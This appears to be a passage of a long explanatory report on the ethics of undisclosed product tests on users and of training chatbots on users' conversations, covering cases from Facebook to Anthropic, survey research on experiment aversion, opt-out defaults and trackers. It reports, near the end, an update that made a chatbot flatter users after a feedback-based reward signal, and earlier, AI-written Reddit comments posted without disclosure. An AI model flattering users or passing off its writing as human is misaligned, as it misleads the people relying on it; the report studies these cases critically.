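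## Are people wronged by tests they are not told about?

Most people in a hidden test never learn about it, so the public debate is based on the few tests that came to light. Some of these tests wronged people because the testers lied to them or treated them in a way that nobody would defend as a general practice. Others did little more than a company does whenever it changes its product. Surveys suggest that many people dislike both kinds, and researchers have argued since 2019 about whether people object to testing itself or only to some of the things tested.

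### Two experiments on Facebook users

For one week in 2012, Facebook altered the emotional tone of the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people. Researchers from Facebook and Cornell University wanted to know whether emotions spread from person to person online, and published their results in a leading scientific journal in 2014. Critics asked when the users had agreed to this. According to McKee, the team replied that users had agreed by accepting Facebook's data use policy, which let the company use their information for purposes including "testing, research and service improvement".

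That reply is mistaken because permission to use information about users is different from permission to change what they see. The policy covered only the use of information, but the experiment changed what users saw. Someone who accepts such a clause may expect Facebook to look for faults in its software, but probably does not expect researchers to try to change her mood. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, she has not authorised them to do so.

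Facebook had a better defence. Its software already chose which posts people saw, and the company could have changed the selection for everyone without asking. If a gloomier feed and a more cheerful one were both acceptable for everyone, Meyer's argument would allow a random comparison. But deliberately making every user's feed gloomier would be hard to justify. The researchers were also looking for an effect on people's emotions, so they had to accept that some people might feel worse.

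An ethics review board would not necessarily have insisted on consent. In July 2010 James Fowler, of the University of California, San Diego, asked his university's board to approve an experiment on whether Facebook users would vote in that year's midterm elections. The board agreed to waive consent after Fowler argued that the risk was minimal, users had already given Facebook the right to run such studies, asking so many people would cost too much, and people who knew about the experiment might behave differently.

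*Experiments in Social Media* (2019) finds only the last of these reasons convincing. Websites collect agreement to cookies with a single click, so asking need not be burdensome. The application also listed loss of confidentiality as the main concern and did not treat a changed election result as a risk. The risk to any one user was probably minimal. The larger danger was to everyone governed by the winners, including people who had never used Facebook, and a board that considers only the risks to participants will miss it.

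### False scores, missing praise and machine-written messages

In 2014 the public learned that OkCupid, a dating website, had given some users false match scores. The company wanted to find out how much of its matching algorithm's apparent success came from people getting on well merely because the site said they were compatible. The question was sensible, but users relied on the scores to decide whom to write to and perhaps whom to meet. Few people would accept a dating site that gave everyone false scores, so Meyer's argument does not cover the test.

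A test by Pearson Education, which makes teaching software, caused a similar outcry in 2018 with much less reason. Pearson had randomly assigned schools to one of three versions of a program for mathematics and computer science students. Two versions showed encouraging messages while students worked on problems, and the third showed none. As Meyer and colleagues point out, the earlier software had offered no encouragement either, and they knew of nobody who had objected. The students who got no messages attempted more problems, so if Pearson had added the messages for everyone without testing them, it would probably have made the program worse.

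It is hard to see how Pearson wronged anybody by leaving out a few encouraging words. The students' one fair complaint was that people generally cannot stop using software that their course requires. Pearson could have addressed this by telling the schools about the test and letting them decide.

More recent tests have used AI to write the messages people receive. In late 2022 the peer-support service Koko sent messages that AI had helped to write. Its co-founder made the trial public in January 2023, after it had ended. In 2024 and 2025 researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on the discussion site Reddit without disclosing this. People who turn to peer support are often in distress and expect a reply from another person, so it may matter to them whether a machine helped to write it, even if the reply is good.

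The Zurich study is also harder to defend than a product test. A chatbot company can say that its users would have received some version of the product anyway, but Reddit's readers would have received no comments from the university's AI without the study. They were not the university's customers and had accepted no terms from it, so the researchers could not appeal to a general permission to improve a service.

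### A forty-line limit

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software. In its plan mode, Claude writes a plan for the programmer to approve before it changes any code. In March 2026 a paying user who posts as ramoz on Hacker News, a technology forum, complained that the plans had shrunk to little more than lists of code changes. Claude had reported that it was following instructions to keep plans to 40 lines, leave out sections on context and delete prose. The user accused Anthropic in a post of experimenting on its customers without telling them.

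The Anthropic engineer who ran the test replied that newer models need less direction, so shorter plans might let people do the same work while reaching their usage limits less often. Of the several versions the engineer had tried, ramoz and a few thousand others had received the strictest, with the 40-line limit. Early results showed little effect on usage limits, so the engineer had ended the test. The user thanked the engineer, apologised for the noise and said that a shorter plan would be fine if it explained what was about to happen and why.

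On this account, the test had a reasonable aim, and the engineer stopped it when the benefit failed to appear. The choice of measure was weaker. The engineer noted that a plan keeps the model on track and gives the user confidence in what the model is about to do, but figures on usage limits are weak evidence of either. A programmer who could not follow a terse plan might approve it anyway and discover the mistake days later.

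One participant in the discussion asked whether the critics would rather Anthropic changed things for everyone at once without testing, which is Meyer's argument in brief. Another replied that Anthropic could instead keep each person in the same group, so that the tool did not change from day to day. A third suggested recruiting users who knew they were trying new versions. Both proposals would have let the engineer compare long and short plans, although volunteers might not have been typical users.

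Other complaints were about how undisclosed tests affect people who depend on the tool. An organisation evaluating whether Claude Code helps its programmers cannot tell whether a bad result comes from the tool or from a test. One user reported spending an estimated 400 hours on rules that made Claude's behaviour predictable, to protect against psychological and financial harm, and called the idea of being randomly selected for a test horrifying. Another commenter pointed out that people use language models in hiring. If a provider secretly tests two versions, job applicants could be treated differently, and the employer could not explain why.

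A month later Anthropic ran a test that upset people who were not in it. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month*, reports that the public pricing page stopped including Claude Code in the $20 monthly plan and listed it only on plans costing $100 or more. Anthropic's head of growth said the company was running a small test on about 2% of new subscribers and that existing subscribers were unaffected. But the company had changed the page for everybody. It restored the page within hours and called the wider change a mistake.

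Willison, who teaches people to use Claude Code, spent an hour trying to work out what had happened and lost some of his trust in the company. He blames a "testing" culture in which even a bad idea seems worth trying in case it surprises people. Counting how many new customers paid the higher price would have missed the harm he describes, because it fell on existing customers and on people deciding whether to rely on the product.

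Around the same time, on March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, roughly how much the model thinks before it answers, outside any announced test. It did so because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic later named this as one of three changes behind reports that Claude's answers had got worse, and said it had resolved all three problems by April 20. The new default plausibly reached far more people than the 40-line plan limit did, and nobody had asked them either. A rule requiring consent only for randomised tests would have covered the plan limit but not this change.

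### Do people object to tests or to what companies test?

Complaints on a forum come from people annoyed enough to write. To find out how common such reactions are, Meyer and colleagues ran 16 survey experiments in 2019 with 5,873 participants, covering nine areas that included hospital care, self-driving cars and retirement savings. In one story, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly catheter infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. Some participants read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, others that the director put up posters, and the rest that the director randomly assigned patients to a doctor with a badge or a room with a poster.

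Participants rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the test 2.74. No version of the story mentioned consent, but in the four experiments where the researchers sorted people's explanations, 18% of those who read about a test complained that patients had not agreed or been told. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a change for everyone made that complaint. About a quarter of those who read about a test objected to experimenting on people, using phrases such as "guinea pigs". Only one of 791 people said anything similar about an untested change, although it exposed patients to the same uncertainty.

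About one in ten participants thought the experts already knew, or should know, what worked. This may help explain why companies keep quiet about tests. An engineer who shortens everyone's plans appears to know what is best, but comparing two lengths means admitting they don't know. The pattern was just as strong among people with more scientific training and among the staff of a large American health system.

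Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, use desserts to explain what they see as a flaw in the analysis. Suppose that 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts. If a restaurant serves everyone the same dessert, whether dairy or peanut, 30% object. If it assigns the two desserts at random, 60% object, although nobody minds random assignment itself, because people object if they find either dessert unacceptable.

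Meyer and colleagues compared the rating of each test with the average ratings of A and of B, and each participant rated only one of the three. Dietvorst and colleagues argued that the right comparison was with each person's less preferred option. They estimated the rating of that option by pairing ratings of A with ratings of B, as if one person had given both. People who like one option tend to like the other, so they asked 99 new participants to rate both, found a correlation of 0.33, and used it to form the pairs. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the apparent dislike of testing disappeared, with an average rating of 3.48 for the tests and 3.44 for the worse option.

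A rough calculation with the original percentages gives a similar picture. If a share a of people objects to A, a share b objects to B, and the two objections have a correlation of r, the share that objects to at least one of them is

a + b − ab − r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

In the retirement savings scenario, 19.4% objected to each policy. If the correlation r is 0.33, about 30% should object to at least one. The table applies the formula to all seven scenarios. These estimates are approximate because Dietvorst and colleagues measured the correlation between ratings on a five-point scale, not between objections.

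| Scenario | Object to A | Object to B | Object to A or B (estimate) | Object to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 16% | 9% | 20% | 21% |
| Self-driving cars | 12% | 19% | 24% | 28% |
| Retirement savings | 19% | 19% | 30% | 37% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9% | 10% | 15% | 17% |
| Reducing poverty | 24% | 11% | 28% | 35% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12% | 28% | 32% | 32% |
| Basic income | 21% | 19% | 30% | 22% |

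On average, an estimated 26% or so would object to at least one policy, and 27% objected to the test. But the test drew noticeably more objections than the estimate for retirement savings and poverty, and fewer for basic income. The correction therefore removes most of the effect, but it doesn't show that nobody dislikes testing.

The critics had a different complaint about the hospital story. Badges and posters are cheap, so a director who knows of both and withholds one from some patients seems to be risking lives needlessly. Participants who read about only one option had no reason to think this. In another story, about a doctor who randomly prescribes one of two blood pressure drugs, participants might have suspected an illegal medical trial. Meyer and colleagues did not accept that their analysis had a problem, and said the critics had reached a different conclusion by combining new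 data with old data.

The critics' own experiments had suggested from the start that people judge an experiment by the policies it tests. In *Critical condition* (2020), Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn asked people about changes to company policy and about experiments that tested them. When people found every policy acceptable, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one policy unacceptable, they objected to the experiment, but less than to the policy itself. Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments*, an interview about this research, compares an experiment to a basket, which people dislike when it has bad things in it.

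### What happens when one person judges all three

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris, Meyer and colleagues (2020) directly measured what both sides had been estimating. They asked each of 1,955 people to rate policy A, policy B and a test of the two, so they could compare each person's rating of the test with their rating of the policy they liked less, as the critics had demanded. Three of the five scenarios were ones the critics had preferred.

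In four of the five scenarios, people still rated the test lower than the less preferred policy. In the retirement scenario, the less preferred policy averaged 3.77 and the test 3.36. The dessert explanation cannot account for this, because it predicts that people would rate the test about as high as the worse option. About a quarter of participants objected to the test but to neither policy. Self-driving cars were the exception, with 3.31 for the less preferred design and 3.62 for the test. People who think one design may be dangerous could reasonably want the carmaker to find out.

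The participants were also divided: across the five scenarios, 44% ranked the test as the worst of the three choices and 37% ranked it as the best. A company that says its users would mind being in a test, or that they would not, will be wrong about many of them.

Later work has narrowed the claim but not settled it. A team from Boston University and Aarhus University ran one exact repeat of an earlier study and six variations with different scenarios. According to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, the team worried that a general aversion to experiments would be a serious problem for policy. The exact repeat reproduced the effect, but the variations mostly did not, so the team concluded that the effect was neither general nor robust.

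Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the variations changed too much at once. Participants judged several hospitals on six measures each, whereas the original asked for one judgement of one decision, and they may have stopped paying attention. Some of the six measures did show aversion. The objection has some merit, but an effect that depends so much on the wording of a story is a poor guide to how people will react to a particular test.

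The wording may matter because people bring different assumptions to different subjects. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the test below the option they liked less, and 6% to 35% rated it above their favourite. Aversion was weakest for trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, where hardly anyone could have thought that doctors already knew the answer. This fits the earlier finding that some people expect experts to know, and it suggests that a company could reduce objections by explaining what it does not know.

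Asking for consent seems to help less than one might expect. Vogt and colleagues report that, in separate research, substantial shares of people objected to such experiments even when the scenario included asking participants for consent. So some objectors want something other than a consent form, perhaps an assurance that nobody will get an inferior treatment.

These studies all ask what people think of a decision in a story. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, also gave people a decision with consequences. A German programme offers poor households vouchers to replace inefficient refrigerators, and the researchers wanted to compare two ways of encouraging them to use the vouchers. When people judged the morality of the options in a story, 39% thought a randomised test was the best choice. When another group's choices could determine what happened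 to 200 real households, 72% chose the test, as did 67% of a small group of officials and others who work on such programmes.

Many people who feel uneasy about an experiment may therefore still want one when there is something to learn. But the participants were choosing for other people, and they had a reason to want good data because they could earn money by later predicting which method had worked. The study shows that people will approve tests on others, as company managers do. It cannot show that the 200 households would have agreed, and consent requires their agreement.

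Surveys also cannot establish whether a hidden test wrongs someone. A majority can be untroubled by a practice that wrongs a minority, and people can resent a test that did them no wrong, as with Pearson. But the surveys can identify the kinds of test that people find hardest to accept, which can then be judged on their merits.

### Deception, distress and dependence

Deception is the clearest wrong, because it wrongs people even when it does not harm them. OkCupid's users would have had grounds for complaint even if every false match had led to a good date, because they had asked for the company's opinion and it misrepresented that opinion. But a chatbot company that tries a slightly different tone on some users without telling them has said nothing false, unless it has promised that everyone gets the same version.

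*Critical condition* found that people tolerate deception when every policy being compared is acceptable. That finding need not count against this view, because an acceptable policy can include a trivial deception, and false match scores were not trivial. The important question is whether people use the false information to make their own decisions. By that standard, a chatbot that claimed to be a human counsellor would wrong the person confiding in it, even if its advice was good.

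A test that is harmless on average may still harm vulnerable people. Random assignment does not avoid people who are ill or grieving. If 5% of the people in Facebook's experiment were depressed, it included about 35,000 depressed people. Suppose that a gloomier feed seriously upsets 5% of people and leaves the rest unaffected. The average change in mood would be small, and a researcher who looked only at the average could report that the feed had little effect.

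A company cannot know who is vulnerable without studying its users more closely, which creates a privacy problem. But it can avoid experimenting with the parts of a product that vulnerable people are likely to use. The woman asking for help with a letter to her brother may not care whether the company is testing a new font, but she would have reason to care if it were testing how far the chatbot should take her side. A company can tell these tests apart without knowing anything about her.

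Paying users have a stronger complaint, but users who pay nothing can have one too. The programmers who got 40-line plans were paying the same price as those who got longer ones. Anthropic could reply that they had bought access to a changing service, and that it could have shortened the plans for every subscriber. This is a good reply to a programmer who demands a veto over changes, but a weaker one to a programmer who wants to be told about them, because he had come to depend on the plans and could not work out why they had changed. Someone who relies on a free chatbot for advice about her medicines has the same interest in knowing.

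A person who gets the worse version has merely had bad luck if nobody knew beforehand which version was worse. This is different if the company expected one version to be worse for users and wanted to find out how much they would tolerate. The test of the $20 plan came close to this, since a subscription without Claude Code is plainly worth less to a programmer at the same price. But the company was free to set its prices, and new customers could see what they were buying. A hidden reduction in the quality of answers would be harder to excuse, because people would go on trusting the answers.

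The last difference is that people cannot withdraw from a test they do not know about. Someone who notices that something is wrong may blame herself or her instructions. Telling people about each test would sometimes spoil it, as it would have spoiled Fowler's study of voting. A company could instead offer one setting that keeps a user out of all optional tests. The setting reveals nothing about any particular test, so the results stay usable. If a tenth of ten million users switched it on, nine million would remain available for testing.

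People who opted out would differ from those who stayed, and some would be the people a change is most likely to upset, so the company might learn about such harms later than it should. Those who opted out would also still receive whichever version won the test. The opt-out setting would not have helped OkCupid's users unless they had known enough to use it, and a company that lies to people in a test can hardly defend itself by saying they didn't opt out. But the setting would let people like the programmer with 400 hours of carefully built rules refuse tests without giving up the product, as they must now.

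## Do users know about the terms and have a real choice?

An opt-out setting protects only people who know about it, understand it and are able to use it. Most of the evidence concerns training, since companies rarely let users opt out of tests. It suggests that a large share of users have never made a decision about training.

### Six companies and 28 documents

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI told American users about training. The Stanford researchers chose these six companies because all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for companies that build the most advanced models. By some estimates, the six hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market.

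The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. Some of these documents were too general, so the team also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected whatever the sign-up screens, chat window and settings linked to. They read the resulting 28 documents by hand against a list of practices drawn mostly from California's privacy law, and a second person reviewed each reader's work.

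All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied on a notice in the chat window, in which Amazon reserved the right to review and keep conversations to develop its AI models. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic explained how to opt out, while Meta gave no clear way to do so and Amazon mentioned no opt-out. The paper's summary entry for Google lists an opt-out, which contradicts the main text. There, the researchers could not clearly find one, and ordinary users would presumably have had the same trouble.

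The terms were hard to find. To learn how OpenAI used chats, the researchers needed its main privacy policy, an addendum on data processing and four pages of frequently asked questions. At nearly every company, they found secondary documents describing practices that the main policy left out. Most companies email customers about big changes to the main policy, but not when they issue or revise a secondary document.

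The audit covers what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. A company that wrote that it "may" train on uploaded files might not do so, and one that did not mention removing health details might remove them anyway. Only Microsoft listed the kinds of identifying information it removes before training. Users rely on the same documents, so the gaps matter even if companies' practices are better than the documents suggest.

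Several of these policies have changed since May 2025. Anthropic, which used to ask first, now trains on users' chats unless they refuse. OpenAI has started to show advertisements to some ChatGPT users. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reports that OpenAI turns on personalised advertising by default for Free and Go users, and uses their past chats to choose the advertisements if ChatGPT's memory is on. In August 2026 OpenAI added a notice about outside trackers to its privacy policy.

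### What users know

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a summer 2024 survey of 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. The researchers found them by screening 3,270 adults chosen to match the population. About 54% did not know that companies could train on their chats, and another 11% believed that companies did not. Only 14% knew that they could opt out.

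Even fewer people act. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly, and left privacy out of the invitation to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. Just 7%, about 15 people, had opted out of training. Many also wrongly thought that opting out would make a model forget what it had already learned from them.

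DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 found that 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. When the company told them, 58% said they were uncomfortable with it. DuckDuckGo had a reason to want this result because it offers a rival chat service that it markets as private. Its sample also included people who do not use AI. But its awareness figure is close to the British one.

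Some of the gap between the 58% who are uncomfortable and the 7% who have opted out may arise because people exaggerate their worries in surveys and their behaviour shows what they really think. But people who did not know about the training could not act on their discomfort. Malki and colleagues describe other users who found the technology overwhelming or had become cynical about whether any precaution would help. Users who have given up may leave the switch on without agreeing to the training.

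*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% called chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, which put it above the contents of their email. Users may still not notice how much they reveal. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), researchers added a privacy panel to a chatbot and asked people to remove personal details from their messages. Seven participants said the experience made them think more about privacy or become more careful, and one had never considered how much they were "feeding the chatbots without knowing it".

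Users who find the training opt-out may still not understand it well enough to make an informed choice. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) compared privacy controls for chatbots that people turn to for emotional support. Of the participants shown a training opt-out, 14% had used one in such conversations, while 46% of those shown a delete button had used one. One participant said, "I don't really know enough about how AI models are trained". Others were unsure whether their chats would train a private copy or the model that everybody uses. By Beauchamp and Faden's test of material information, users plainly need to know which model their chats would train.

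### What people think when they see the inferences

A company can also learn things that a user never typed. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them. Each participant exported their chat history, and the researchers' software extracted facts, made inferences from them and scored each inference for sensitivity. For example, it might infer from a request to polish a sick-leave note that the writer feels pressure to work while ill. Participants could trace every inference back to the messages behind it.

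They judged 215 of these inferences and reacted with more curiosity than distress. Most found at least one that made them uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it was right and they did not want the system to have that information. They generally accepted that the chatbot's provider would make and use such inferences, but were much less comfortable with advertisers or other companies' apps having them.

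People willing to give researchers their chat histories are probably less concerned about privacy than most, and 18 of them cannot represent all users. But the study gives companies some support, because it suggests that some users who know more will still agree. The participants wanted to allow some uses and forbid others. A single switch for training does not let them do that, and it does not cover use by advertisers.

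### Unread terms and preset choices

The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people read terms by inviting 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. On average, students spent less than a minute on terms of service that would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment.

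Defaults have a large effect because people who have not read the terms have little reason to change a setting. In an experiment published in 2002, Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. When people had to tick a box to be notified, 48% agreed. When they had to tick a box to avoid being notified, 96% stayed in. So about half of the people counted as willing in the second version would not have ticked a box to agree.

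People care more about a record of their mother's illness than about an invitation to more surveys, and those with strong views should be harder to steer. But the awareness figures suggest that most chatbot users have not formed a view on training.

The wording of the setting matters too. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone", and King and colleagues object that this makes people feel guilty about refusing. The label is accurate, because training on chats does improve the model, but it describes the benefit and not the downside. A user who glances at it might not realise that it refers to her conversations. "Let OpenAI train on my chats" would be clearer and just as short.

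### Anthropic's new terms

Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. On August 28 it announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of its programming tool Claude Code through those accounts. The new terms did not apply to customers on its business and education plans.

Existing users saw a pop-up window about the change. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), they had until October 8, extended from September 28, to accept the terms and decide whether to allow training. After that, they would have to choose before they could continue using Claude. The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats, and users could change their training choice later in the settings. Anthropic would keep chats for five years if users allowed training and for 30 days if they refused.

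Anthropic said the data would help it build more capable models and strengthen its safeguards against scams and abuse. Loizos (2025), in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, suspected that competition with OpenAI and Google for good training data mattered more. Both explanations can be true, and neither affects whether users agreed.

Anthropic's notice was much better than a quiet edit to a privacy policy. Anthropic asked every existing user, required an answer, left old chats alone and did not take features away from people who said no. But Loizos described a large "Accept" button with the training switch beneath it, in smaller print and already turned on. A programmer who pressed the button to get back to work had allowed training, perhaps without noticing the switch. Two buttons of equal size would also have taken one click, and would have given Anthropic a real decision from each user.

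In a report for a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Wheeler (2025) classed the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler also noted that Anthropic may process some content even after a user has opted out. King and colleagues regretted that none of the six companies now asked users first.

The rule about resumed chats is easy to overlook. If the woman had written her letter with Claude in March and reopened the conversation in November to write a second one, what she wrote in March could have become available for training. She would have agreed to the new terms in between, but probably without thinking about a letter from half a year before.

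### What refusal costs

Users can turn off training in Claude or ChatGPT and keep using the chatbot. Some other services make refusing harder. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI, quotes a person who said they could get an email feature only by letting the provider train on all their emails. Another said that when they tried to opt out, the company asked for screenshots showing that its models held their personal information. These comments come from annoyed people and nobody checked them, so they illustrate the obstacles but don't show how common they are.

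People who dislike a company's terms can also leave in theory, but switching among the six large companies only replaces one default with another. King and colleagues mention alternatives, such as the privacy company Proton, which keeps no logs of chats, and models with downloadable weights that people can run on their own computers. These take effort to use and sometimes give worse answers. In the study of emotional support, only 4% of participants shown the option of processing chats on their own device had used it, and participants saw it as technically complex. A user who has spent months teaching a chatbot her preferences also has to start again if she switches.

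Some people cannot leave a chatbot service because they need it for work or school. Two-thirds of the weekly users in Grosse and Ebert's survey used a chatbot at work. If the employer has a business account, the provider usually does not train on its chats, but the employer makes that decision and can often read what employees type. Without a business account, employees may use their personal accounts, where the consumer default applies to their clients' details as well as their own. A pupil whose teacher sets homework with a chatbot is in a similar position. Claude for Education is exempt from the consumer terms, but a school that has not bought such a plan may leave its pupils to sign up by themselves.

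Faden and Beauchamp require consent to be substantially free of control by others. When an employer or school pressures people to use a chatbot, the chatbot company does not apply the pressure, but it receives the resulting data. A free and visible opt-out from training largely solves this, because a pupil can use the chatbot for homework and still refuse to let the company train on her data. No similar opt-out exists for a pupil who does not want the company to test an unfinished version on her.

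### Why businesses are asked first

King and colleagues found that OpenAI's different treatment of business customers and consumers is typical of the industry, and they call it a two-tiered system. Duties of confidentiality justify part of the difference, but consumers' chats can be just as sensitive.

Subscribers to Claude Pro and Max pay money and face the same preset switch as people on the free plan, which weakens the argument companies might make that consumers provide data in place of payment. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, most participants were also unwilling to trade their data for better features.

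Bargaining power explains the pattern better. A bank that wants accounts for 20,000 employees has lawyers who read the contract, and it can take the whole order elsewhere if it dislikes the training clause. A consumer who objects costs the company at most one subscription, and most consumers never learn that the clause exists. Regulators can get consumers the protection that the bank negotiates for itself, which is why King and colleagues want lawmakers to require opt-in consent for training.

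### Teenagers

Consent also requires competence, and many chatbot users are children. King and colleagues concluded that four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in training. Google did so for users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and did not mention treating teenagers differently from adults, so the researchers inferred that the adult default applied. Their evidence on Amazon is again inconsistent, because their summary table lists the company as not allowing teenagers to have accounts.

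Microsoft said it did not train on signed-in users under 18. Anthropic barred minors from Claude but did not require proof of age at signup, so a 15-year-old could enter a false birth date and receive the adult terms.

Medical researchers usually need a parent's permission to enrol a child, and also ask for the child's own agreement if the child is old enough to give it. Google's arrangement for teenagers includes only the teenager's agreement. Requiring a parent's permission as well is awkward for chatbots, because teenagers may ask them about things they hide at home. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of adult AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, a parent or a doctor, and there is no reason to expect teenagers to be more open with those people. A parent could give general permission without reading any chats, but wouldn't know how private the chats were.

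Leaving minors out of training avoids the problem, and King and colleagues recommend that, at a minimum, companies never include them by default. Models might then serve teenagers worse, having been trained on fewer of their questions. A company could partly make up for this by recruiting teenagers for a defined project, with pay and their parents' permission. But a company can exclude only the children it recognises, and checking everyone's documents or guessing ages from conversations would mean collecting more data about adults too.

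### Trackers that stay on after a refusal

Users who refuse to let a company train on their conversations have to trust that the refusal works, because outsiders cannot inspect the company's training data. Outsiders can, however, watch what a browser sends after a user refuses tracking cookies. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues did this for nine chatbots in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a study led by the Madrid institute IMDEA Networks.

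*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a May 2026 test in which researchers typed health-related questions into AI chatbots and ignored, rejected or accepted the cookies. They repeated the test with guest, free and paid accounts where these existed. Every chatbot contacted at least one advertising or tracking company, and the researchers counted 44 outside organisations in all. Six of the nine chatbot websites passed on something from the conversation itself, such as its link or title. After the researchers rejected cookies, 80.8% of the third-party services remained active.

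That figure should be read with some care, because a service that remains active may be receiving less data than before, and some services do jobs such as reporting errors. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, reports the more telling finding that trackers at four of the nine chatbots kept collecting data after the refusal. Cornelißen adds that the researchers saw no clear difference between free and paid accounts.

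LeakyLM, the institute's website for the project, reported in May that rejecting cookies on Claude stopped Anthropic from forwarding data to eleven advertising and marketing platforms. But Intercom, a customer-support service, still received the web address of each chat that a logged-in user opened. ChatGPT sent each chat's title to Google Analytics for logged-in users on the free plan, whether they accepted or rejected cookies. A title such as "Coping with Mum's dementia" would reveal private information about a user's family.

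Critics think the researchers overstated the danger. In *LeakyLM*, ndurner points out that the May report had no evidence that anyone at a tracking company read a conversation, and that a leaked link would have opened the chat only on Grok and in some configurations of Perplexity. The team also tested each configuration only once, and only from Spain. These are good reasons not to call the finding mass eavesdropping, but they do not explain why the data was still sent after people had said no.

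Ordinary websites do this too. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) found that they made an average of 43 requests to trackers before the visitor chose anything, 219 after the visitor accepted and 45 after the visitor refused. Refusing therefore prevents most of the additional tracking but doesn't stop what had already started.

Companies can give users an effective way to refuse. *Tracking Conversations*, a separate study of 20 chatbots, examined the private or temporary chats that ten of them offer and found no exposure of identity or content to third parties in those sessions. Only eight of the 20 privacy policies named the third parties that receive data.

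None of this proves that any company trains on the chats of people who opted out. Training and advertising run on different systems, and a company that broke an explicit promise about training would risk a case like those the FTC has brought. But outsiders discovered the trackers only because anyone with the right tools can see browser traffic. A fault in the filter that keeps chats out of a training set could go unnoticed for years unless the company let an independent auditor check it.

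### The comparison with surgery

Defenders of current terms can point out that patients do not read surgical consent forms closely either. If patients can consent to an operation by signing a form they do not understand, it seems odd to require more for a chatbot.

Medical consent is imperfect. In 2015 Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of people in clinical trials, which have stricter consent rules than ordinary surgery. About three-quarters of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, and only about half understood that researchers would assign them to a treatment at random. Both figures are far above the 14% of weekly chatbot users who knew that they could opt out of training. The trial participants did better largely because someone had explained the trial to them in person.

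A patient who skims the consent form still knows the main fact, that a surgeon is going to operate on her. The operation does not go ahead by default if she never sees the form. She can ask the surgeon questions, and the surgeon has a professional duty to put her interests first. Steinberg's argument about ignorance applies here, because institutions that protect the patient can make up for much of what she does not know. A chatbot user who has not read the terms may not know there is anything to decide, and has nobody to ask.

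The comparison is more useful as a guide to what companies should do. Surgeons ask for consent without expecting patients to study 28 documents, so companies can still ask users who will not read long terms. Before the first chat, a chatbot company could show one sentence saying that it would like to train its models on the user's conversations and may keep them for years, with yes and no buttons of the same size. Some people would click without reading even that. The woman with the letter could answer in about ten seconds, and it would then be reasonable to hold her to her answer.

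## How large are the risks to people whose chats are used, and can they withdraw?

Review boards can waive consent when a study poses no more than minimal risk, so a company that trains on chats by default has a good defence if the practice is nearly harmless. Whether a risk is minimal depends on how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. Training on chats may lead the model to give bad advice to anyone who uses it, and the chats themselves may leak from the company's systems. A user who decides that either risk is too great needs a way to withdraw her chats.

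### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented harm from training on user feedback comes from an update that made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's standard model at the time, flatter users, and that OpenAI later withdrew. The update combined a new reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings with other changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory and fresher data.

When OpenAI trains a model, it weights and combines several reward signals, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

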